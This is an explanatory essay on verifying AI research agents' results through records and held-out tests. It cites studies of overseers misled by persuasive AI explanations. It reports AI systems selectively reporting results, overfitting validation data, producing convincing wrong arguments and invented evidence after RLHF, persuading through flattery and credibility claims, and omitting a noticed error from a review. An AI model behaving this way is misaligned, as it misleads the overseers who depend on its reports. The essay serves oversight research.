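# Verifying the Work of AI Research Agents Without Relying on Their Explanations

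## What research agents produce and what an overseer has to decide

A research agent is an AI system that plans studies, writes and runs code, analyses the results and reports them with little human help. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers connect the model to tools such as a programming environment and a literature search, then run it in a loop in which it picks an action, receives the outcome and picks the next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as a research agent if the system, and not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

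The overseer is the person, team or separate AI system that decides whether to accept the agent's result. Some of these decisions are small, such as whether to merge a code change. Others are larger, such as how a company trains its next model or, with agents like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, whether a safety technique works.

Agents write well, which makes the overseer's decision harder than it sounds. A language model can supply a clear motivation, a plausible mechanism and an answer to each objection as easily for a false result as for a true one. The overseer therefore needs checks whose results don't depend on how good the argument is.

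Earlier research machines did not pose this problem. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" of two decades ago, which proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. It logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, rather than writing a defence of its findings, so anyone could trace a claim back to the experiment behind it.

### One cycle of work

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to make a chat model give fewer false answers. The agent later reports that its new training method cuts the model's rate of false answers from 20% to 14%, or from 100 to 70 on a test of 500 questions. How did the agent get this result, and how much of its work did the overseer see?

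OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate), using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The first step is choosing a question, which is still mostly done by people. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced for its researchers in the first eight months of 2026. The overseer therefore knows the question, although a goal like "fewer false answers" leaves much unspecified.

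Next the agent makes a plan. It picks a training method, a version of the model to compare against, a set of test questions and a rule for what counts as false. Unless the overseer asks for the plan at this point, they may see it only as a paragraph in the final report, which the agent writes after seeing the results.

Agents also write code to prepare the data, train the model and score its answers. The overseer can usually open these files, but reading them all is harder. At Anthropic, human code review had already become the bottleneck as its model Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

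Most of the history of the agent's work comes from its training runs, and by default the overseer sees almost none of it. The agent trains the model, looks at the score, changes a setting and trains again. Some runs crash, and some finish with a worse score than the old model. Each run leaves log files and saved answers. Each also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the training examples.

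During the analysis, the agent turns saved answers into percentages. It decides how to handle blank replies and which runs to compare. The overseer then receives a table and a written report of a few pages, which gives the method, the two percentages and the reasons for believing them.

### Claim, explanation and record

What the overseer receives at the end of all this falls into three parts, and it pays to keep them apart.

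The claim is the statement that is true or false, in this example that a training method lowers the model's rate of false answers from 20% to 14%. The explanation is the prose the agent writes to support the claim. The agent might write that its method teaches the model to notice when its memory of a fact is weak, that earlier methods failed because they punished all errors alike, and that the improvement cannot come from shorter answers because the length barely changed. The record is the code, data, logs, saved outputs and list of all runs that the work left behind.

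An overseer can mark the 500 saved answers and count the correct ones, and the count doesn't depend on how well the agent explains its work. The record can still be unreliable, because the agent wrote the code and may have write access to the logs. A list of runs is much weaker evidence if the agent can delete entries from it than if the computing system keeps it automatically.

And often much of the record is missing. Ding and colleagues checked what a reviewer could inspect in the public material on 24 research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces (step-by-step logs of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and it covers only public releases, so a company's own staff may well have more to go on. With the code alone, the overseer of the invented study could see how a script arrives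 at 14%, but not how many other numbers the agent obtained before that one.

### Being informed and being convinced

Suppose the overseer gives the claim a 50% chance of being true before reading the explanation and an 80% chance afterward. Has the overseer learned anything?

That depends on what the agent would have written if the claim were false. An overseer is informed when their belief changes because of evidence that depends on whether the claim is true, and only convinced when their belief would have changed either way. If the training method did nothing and a fault in the test caused the lower rate, the agent would probably have written the same paragraph about weak memories and punished errors, because it would have had the same number to explain. If so, the overseer was only convinced, since their belief would have risen from 50% to 80% whether or not the method worked.

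The overseer can get a different kind of evidence by testing the retrained model on 500 new questions of the same kind, which the agent has never seen, and counting the false answers. If the true rate of false answers is 14%, the count will be 85 or fewer about 97% of the time. If the rate is still 20%, the count will be that low only about 5% of the time. This evidence does depend on the true rate, so an overseer who bases their belief on the count learns something about that rate.

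An explanation can be informative, and an overseer convinced by one can be right. An agent may find it harder to explain a false result well, or an expert may notice that the proposed mechanism is impossible. But somebody has to measure how much harder it is and how often experts notice, because following a good argument feels the same whether the result is true or false.

### How a well-written report can be wrong

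The agent's claim can be false even when every sentence in its report reads well and most are true. This can happen in at least five ways.

The agent may have had a lucky run. To guard against this, statisticians calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. For 100 false answers against 70, out of 500 each, a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 1%. With the same percentages but only 200 questions, the p-value is about 11%, which is not significant. A significant result where no real effect exists is a false positive. A test that finds no significant effect gives a null result. This does not prove that the effect is absent, because the test may have been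 too small to detect it.

That 1% accounts for luck in which questions the test happened to contain, but not for luck in training. The same method with another random seed might have produced a model that gives false answers 18% of the time, and nobody can tell from a single run.

The test set may also have leaked. If some of the 500 questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. The rate would then really be 14% on those questions but 20% on any others, and the agent might not know about the leak. Information can also leak more slowly, without any copying. If the agent scores forty versions of its method on the same questions and keeps the best, it has fitted the method to those questions. The remedy is to test the method on held-out data that the agent could not see or query while developing it.

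An agent can also choose how to measure false answers. It might count answers that contradict a reference answer, or answers that a second AI model marks as false, and it has to decide whether "I don't know" counts. A model that has only learned to decline more often will give fewer false answers, and perhaps fewer correct ones as well. An agent that computes the rate of false answers in several ways and reports the best result is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one test of a useless method has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, while twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of giving at least one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since each choice of measure can be defended on its own.

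A report can also leave out failures. Suppose the agent tried nine training methods, eight gave null results, and the report describes only the ninth. All the report's figures are accurate, but a reader who knew about the other eight methods would give the 14% much less weight. Those eight appear only in the list of runs.

Finally, the report may describe a clear and sensible method that the code does not follow. For example, the scoring script might skip answers that ran over a time limit, and the retrained model might run over more often. Or the old model might have run with a bad setting, so that its 20% should have been 15%. Running the script again will not reveal the mismatch, because it will print 14% again.

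Scientists faced several of these problems long before AI agents existed, and they developed two practices that often come up in discussions of checking AI research. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan of hypotheses, methods and analyses before anyone sees the results. In the example, the agent would have to commit to one method, the 500 questions, the scoring rule and the number of seeds before any training. An overseer could then compare the report with the plan. A registered report is an article whose plan a journal also reviews and accepts before the results exist. The journal promises to publish the article whatever the results are, so a null result doesn't hurt the researcher's chance of publication.

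### More reports than anyone can read

By late 2026, research agents produce too much for overseers to read all of it closely, including the code, as a general policy. A careful overseer could perhaps do so for one study.

At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI had reported 3.1 on a similar measure in mid-August. At the October rate, a researcher who spent the whole workday checking the agents' work would have between ten and eleven minutes for each hour of agent time. Running time is a crude measure of output, but the agents also complete a larger share of their tasks than before. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without human intervention on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For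 tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

Outside the companies, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so discarding the work would be wasteful. They also point out that peer review assumes an author has already checked the work and answers for it. When agents produce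 more than their user can read, nobody has done that first check, which is a problem for any overseer as well as for journals.

Journals were already short of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites figures showing that submissions to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million in 2025, and that people accepted 22% of review invitations in one large submission system in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. In the paper's own economic model of peer review, the cost of producing research helps to screen its quality, and when that cost falls, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily. Writing good prose used to be part of that cost, but James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, cited in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), observe that writing quality no longer reliably separates good grant applications and papers from bad ones.

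Released results can contain errors. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Other AI systems will have to do some of the reading. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI assistance 91%, and teams that let the AI lead about 37%. The last figure may already be out of date, since, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Newer models presumably do better, but an AI reviewer that receives only the written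 report, like a human one, cannot discover the eight failed training methods the report leaves out, however well it reads.

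## Theory: why a convincing explanation can be weak evidence

In the earlier example, an overseer's belief rose from 50% to 80% because of a paragraph that the agent would probably have written whether or not its method worked. If the overseer can estimate how often an agent writes a convincing report when its claim is true and how often it does so when its claim is false, they can use probability theory to calculate how far their belief should have risen.

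### The likelihood ratio of a convincing report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

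The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose 30% of an agent's claims are true, and it writes a convincing report for 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments. The likelihood ratio of a convincing report is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Such a report raises the odds that a claim is true from 0.43 to 0.51, and the probability from 30% to about 34%.

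Counting claims gives the same result. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 are true, and the agent argues convincingly for 285 of them. It also argues convincingly for 560 of the 700 false ones. An overseer who accepts every convincing report accepts 845 claims, and about two thirds of them are false.

Passing a held-out test is much stronger evidence. Suppose the test detects a real effect 90% of the time (90% power) and has a false-positive rate of 5%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and raises the overseer's belief from 30% to about 89%.

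| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing report | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Unconvincing report | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Passed held-out test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 89% |
| Failed held-out test | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 4% |

With these figures, an unconvincing report is much stronger evidence than a convincing one, so an overseer learns mostly from the unconvincing reports. Those will become rarer as agents write better. If an agent argues convincingly for 99% of its claims, whether true or false, its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the overseer's belief. A convincing report would be as strong evidence as the held-out test only if about 95% of the agent's reports on false claims were unconvincing.

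The agent probably can't make up for this with more arguments, because its answers to different objections aren't independent. If it answered five objections and each answer were an independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.2, the ratios would multiply to about 2.5 and belief would reach 50%. But the same agent wrote all five answers to defend the same number, and if it can explain away one objection to a false result, it can probably explain away the next.

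The starting probability matters too. If only 5% of an agent's claims are true, passing a test with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the probability that a claim is true to just 49%. A starting probability this low could easily occur when ideas take little effort to try.

### What selection does to a good test

The likelihood ratio of 18 holds only if the false-positive rate is 5%. With twenty independent tests of useless methods, the chance of at least one false positive is the 64% mentioned earlier (1 − 0.95²⁰). Suppose an agent runs twenty tests and reports one significant result. Even if the agent were certain to get a significant result whenever one of the methods worked, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Belief would rise from 30% to 40%, not much more than it did after the convincing report.

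Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. Suppose the agent tries 20 training methods that do nothing, and compares each retrained model with the old one, using 1,000 questions for the retrained model and another 1,000 for the old one. All the models give false answers 20% of the time. The standard error of each measured difference (the typical size of its chance error) is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. So the best-scoring of the 20 useless methods will look about 3.3 points better than the old model on average, as if it had cut false answers from 20% to 16.7%.

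With the 500 questions of the original example, the apparent improvement is 4.7 points, which is most of the six points the agent reported. With 1,000 questions, it falls from 3.3 points to 2.4 if the agent measures the old model only once and compares every method with that measurement. Trying more methods increases it slowly, from 3.3 points to 4.5 for the best of 100 methods and 5.8 for the best of 1,000.

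An overseer who knows about all twenty tests can correct for them, most simply by requiring a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%, but one who has only the written report doesn't know to do this.

An agent can also get this effect with one method and one dataset if there are enough researcher degrees of freedom, the choices of data, measure and analysis that a researcher can defensibly make in more than one way. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 samples of random numbers containing no effect, as if from an experiment with 20 people in each group, and measured how often flexible analysis gave a significant result. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate above 5%. The rate was 9.5% when researchers could choose between two related outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they could add ten people per group if the first test found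 no significant result, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four freedoms together, 60.7% of the samples gave a significant result.

They also ran an experiment on 20 students, some of whom listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, these students were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than those who heard a different song (p = 0.04). The data were real and the statistical methods legitimate.

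Reading the justification for an analysis choice doesn't reveal whether the researcher made it because it gave a significant result. When Simmons and colleagues reviewed about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers discarded reaction times as "too fast" using different cutoffs, including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these is plainly wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives a significant result, and will tend to do so "with convincing self-justification". AI analysts make this easier. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that when defensible analyses are easy to generate, the evidence becomes vulnerable to selective reporting.

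These calculations account only for luck, but selection favours anything that raises a score, including software bugs. In one experiment in *The Little Scientist* (2026), researchers collected many one-shot solutions to a genomics problem from AI agents and kept whichever scored best on a small proxy test. In one of the two pools of solutions, the winner's performance on the full benchmark got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain one solution that did very well on the proxy and badly on the real task.

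### Why a test set wears out

A held-out test detects all of this the first time the overseer uses it. Now suppose the agent never sees the test questions but can submit a model and receive its score any number of times.

An agent that knows nothing about a subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees each sheet's score. Most sheets score within three points of 50%, and the best scores about 54%. The agent then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that every sheet matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. When it takes a majority vote on each question, these slight advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 60%. With 1,000 random sheets, the best single sheet scores about 55% and the majority vote about 79%. The agent would still score about 50% on any new set of questions.

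The difference between picking and combining is an instance of a general result. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) states how the error grows with the number of queries, k, on a test of n questions. If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, the largest error grows no faster than √(log k / n). If the analyst can adapt each query to earlier scores, it can grow as fast as √(k / n). Going from 10 queries to 1,000 multiplies √(log k / n) by about 1.7 and √(k / n) by 10.

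This can happen to an honest analyst who follows a common procedure. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who tries to predict a coin flip from 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst picks 500 variables that correlate with the outcome in the training data, checks that each correlation also appears in the held-out data, and combines them into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data is over 63%, though its true accuracy is 50%. The estimate is too high because the analyst used the same held-out data to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

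Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn from each query. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, which computes each requested quantity on both sets. If the two values are close, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. After a set number of such differences, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, the reusable holdout correctly put the accuracy near 50%. Adding noise to the answers also makes the worst-case error grow more slowly, at roughly k^(1/4)/√n, so going from 10 queries to 1,000 multiplies it by about 3 instead of 10.

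The worst case is far from ordinary practice, though. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions in which people repeatedly submitted models to the same public test, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found the same for AI research agents on eight datasets, even after up to several hundred rounds of feedback, as long as the agents saw only scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", 38 of the 102 improved models they checked had validation results more than 10% better than their results on data the agents hadn't seen.

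If the agent sees only scores, reusing a test may be nearly harmless for judging the final score, but not for judging each claim along the way. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a prediction program in each of 200 rounds, and tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, a rule that picked the best-scoring change adopted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly 20% of all those it adopted. Yet the final programs were about 7 points better than the original, and the reused test overstated their improvement by only 0.4 points. An overseer could therefore use the reused test to judge whether the final program was better, but would be wrong about a fifth of the time in using it to conclude that a particular adopted change had helped.

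Sun and colleagues eliminated the false promotions by returning only the decision to accept or reject and dividing a fixed error budget among all possible sequences of decisions. The final programs were just as good. A simpler correction, which split the budget evenly over every possible comparison, also produced no false promotions, but on the 2,000 examples it was so strict that the programs improved by only 2.4 points.

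### What fixing the plan restores

P-values and confidence intervals are valid only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*.

A statistician designs a test so that, if there is no effect, 5% of the datasets that chance could produce will give a significant result. Which datasets these are depends on the procedure. If the agent chooses a procedure after seeing the data, it gets a false positive whenever any procedure it would be willing to use would give one. With twenty procedures, the probability of this can be anywhere from 5%, if they all fail on the same datasets, to 100%, if no two fail on the same dataset. If the agent commits to a procedure before seeing the data, the probability is 5% whichever procedure it picks.

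The agent's reason for choosing its method doesn't matter either. A method that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing the test, however good the agent's argument for it. The overseer needs a check like this, whose error rate doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation. The check also restores the likelihood ratio of 18 if the test has 90% power.

The plan has to be fixed in advance, and the data have to be new. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents that modify themselves, and its guarantee holds only if the agent's update is frozen before anyone collects the sample that will test it. The overseer also has to see every plan. If an agent deposits twenty plans and reports only the one that worked, the chance of at least one false positive is again 64%.

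Even then, the 5% applies only to the narrow statement that the measured quantity doesn't differ between the two models, while the overseer wants to know whether the claim is true. Suppose that one in five false claims comes with a bad measure or an unsound design, such as a scoring rule that rewards a model for declining to answer, and that these claims pass the test 90% of the time. The false-positive rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 4, and a pass raises belief from 30% to 64%, not 89%. The agent might even have chosen the flawed design before depositing the plan because it was likely to pass, which is called pre-hacking.

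A fixed plan can't guarantee that the data are genuine. If an agent can write anything into the results file, false claims can pass as often as true ones, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1. For some research questions, nobody can write a test with a clear criterion of success.

### Does it matter whether the prediction came first?

Suppose two agents produce the same code, data and result, a fall in false answers from 20% to 14%. One agent predicted the fall in a dated plan, and the other found it while exploring and then wrote an explanation. Should the overseer trust the first agent's result more?

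On one view, it does not matter when someone wrote a claim down. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the timing changes neither probability. The training method works equally well either way, and the 500 questions contain no information about what the agent was thinking.

Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* reviews the philosophical positions on the other side. Strong predictivists hold that successful prediction counts for more in its own right. Weak predictivists value prediction mainly because it shows that the data played no part in building the theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds a third position, that a claim earns support only by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher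 would have done if the data had come out differently. If the exploring agent ran twenty independent tests and would have reported any significant result, its procedure had a 64% chance of producing one from pure noise, compared with 5% for the agent with the plan. The psychologist Daniël Lakens uses Mayo's idea to defend preregistration, which he says lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving the prediction wrong.

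For an overseer, the two views are closer than they look. The first is right for someone who knows everything the agent ran. But an overseer who has only the report knows just that the agent chose to report this result, and the probability of that depends on how many other results it could have reported. In Bayes' rule, the severe tester's 5% and 64% are two possible values for the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The date on the plan matters only because the overseer can use it to decide which value applies.

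Maziarz cites a reply from Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration. Rubin argues that readers don't need to know whether a decision came before or after the data if researchers can show their integrity in other ways, and that a plan helps people judge how severe a test was only when nobody may deviate from it. With agents, one such way could be a complete list of runs that the computing system keeps and the agent cannot edit. This list would serve much of the purpose of a dated plan, although it wouldn't show which analyses the agent would have tried next if the first had failed.

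Aba Szollosi and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, rather than on correct use of significance tests. This standard is harder to apply to research agents, because an overseer who judges a theory by how well it reads is again relying on evidence with a ratio of about 1.2. But a good theory has consequences beyond the result it was written to explain. If the new training method really teaches the model to notice when its memory of a fact is weak, the improvement should be larger for obscure facts than for famous ones. The overseer can test this by writing new questions of both kinds and counting the false answers.

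## Experiments on people and AI judges who read explanations

The likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a convincing report came from invented figures, but experiments can measure real ones. The experimenter needs questions with known answers, arguments for both right and wrong answers, and a count of how often readers end up correct. Many studies of AI explanations record only whether readers found the explanations clear or agreed with the AI more often, and both measures can rise while accuracy stays the same.

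### More agreement without more accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly by giving 320 people recruited online 20 decisions each. Half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, using a table of facts such as study time and absences. The other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about two thirds to three quarters of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

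The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), although people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because people followed wrong predictions more often too, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but the results didn't support it. The extreme style seems to have put readers off, since they followed the AI less often than readers of the neutral style did.

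GPT-4o had the same facts as the participants, so its explanations could add little. A research agent has far more information about its own work than the overseer does, which could make its explanations more useful than GPT-4o's or more misleading.

### Arguing for an assigned answer

GPT-4o always defended its own prediction. To test what happens when a model argues for an answer whether or not it is right, an experimenter has to assign the answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this with 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for each success or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the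 persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio of an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.8 |

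The last column follows from the other two. Quiz takers working alone chose a given answer 70.2% of the time if it was right and 29.8% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4. After Claude had argued for an answer, they chose it 82.4% of the time if it was right and 44.9% if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. So a reader's acceptance of an answer was weaker evidence that it was right if the reader had heard Claude argue for it. Rejection became stronger evidence that the answer was wrong, as one would expect, since the reader had rejected it despite a persuasive argument.

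Whether people benefit from listening to a persuader depends on how often it is right. On these figures, quiz takers would do better with Claude than alone only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. If it did so only 30% of the time, the same share as the true claims in the earlier example, their accuracy would fall from 70% to about 63%.

People partly learned to resist Claude's persuasion. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. Its success declined significantly only when it was arguing for wrong answers. When a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, Claude's later success rate with that person was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that readers discount a source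 after catching it in an error. Readers can catch errors only if they already know some of the answers, and an overseer judging new research often doesn't.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, on a somewhat different set of questions. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for the right answer and fell by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one.

### Asking the model to justify itself

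An overseer can also question the agent, which seems more demanding than reading its report. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of consultants who tried this. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

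When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be more careful, but the conclusion stayed the same. Under further questioning, it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The figure of 72 may include only those who tried to validate the model's output.

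This is evidence about how a model responds to a challenge, and only indirectly about whether people then make worse decisions. Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. The commentator Stephen Downes isn't sure the task had a correct answer at all, and Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023. If two brands were equally good investments, sticking with the first one would be no fault. Still, the replies show why an agent's answers to five objections don't count as five pieces of evidence. The researchers recommend checking a model's output outside the chat. (In debate, a different arrangement, a second AI argues the other side.)

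GPT-4's first tactic, adding more facts, was also the most effective one in a much larger experiment, though that experiment tested political persuasion rather than research review. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change opinions on 707 political issues, in three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants had no correct answer to find, so the researchers measured how far opinions moved and, separately, how many of the models' factual claims were accurate. An AI with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

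Models told only to be persuasive moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But the instruction to focus on facts and evidence also made the models' claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, models averaged under 6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

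The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models seem to make false claims because they run out of accurate facts when they have to produce many. Accuracy doesn't always suffer, since further training on successful conversations made claims about 5 points more accurate and left persuasiveness unchanged. Claims that somebody could check are persuasive even when nobody checks them. If the same applies to research reports, which this experiment can't establish, a large number of specific figures shouldn't reassure an overseer.

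### Training a model for approval

A model can learn to be persuasive without being asked to if its training rewards persuasion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

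The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers compared results on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF, and trained two versions of the question-answering model with different sources of feedback.

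| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific feedback | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general feedback | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so neither group was making less effort. After RLHF, the question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. It had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the students tended to write simple tests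 too. Running a program therefore doesn't protect against errors if the agent can predict the test.

Later work casts doubt on the cause of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the feedback wasn't given the passage. Under those conditions, the language model could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. In the only one of the three settings they tested, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but brought back the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and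 falling accuracy didn't return, so the cuts alone can't account for that pattern.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies also truncate text in training, and that real reviewers don't have time to check long references. Their defence would be stronger if the original paper had described these choices.

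The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it mostly does not affect the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that part of the study. Whatever caused the models to write as they did, people with a few minutes and a financial incentive to be right approved many more of the wrong outputs after the models were trained. An overseer has reason to worry about this with any agent that was rewarded in training for getting its reports accepted.

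### Errors planted in manuscripts

Referees for scientific journals have more expertise than quiz takers and can spend hours on a paper, but in two experiments they missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to referees for the *British Medical Journal*, who on average commented on two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues gave 607 of the journal's referees papers with nine major errors each. The referees found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference.

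*ProReviewer* (2026) compares several AI referees in a similar test, using 115 papers that each contain one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best referee found 27% of the errors, and three systems built on a much larger model found 15% to 21%. In some of the misses, the AI had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review, so an overseer who read only the review would not know the AI had noticed it.

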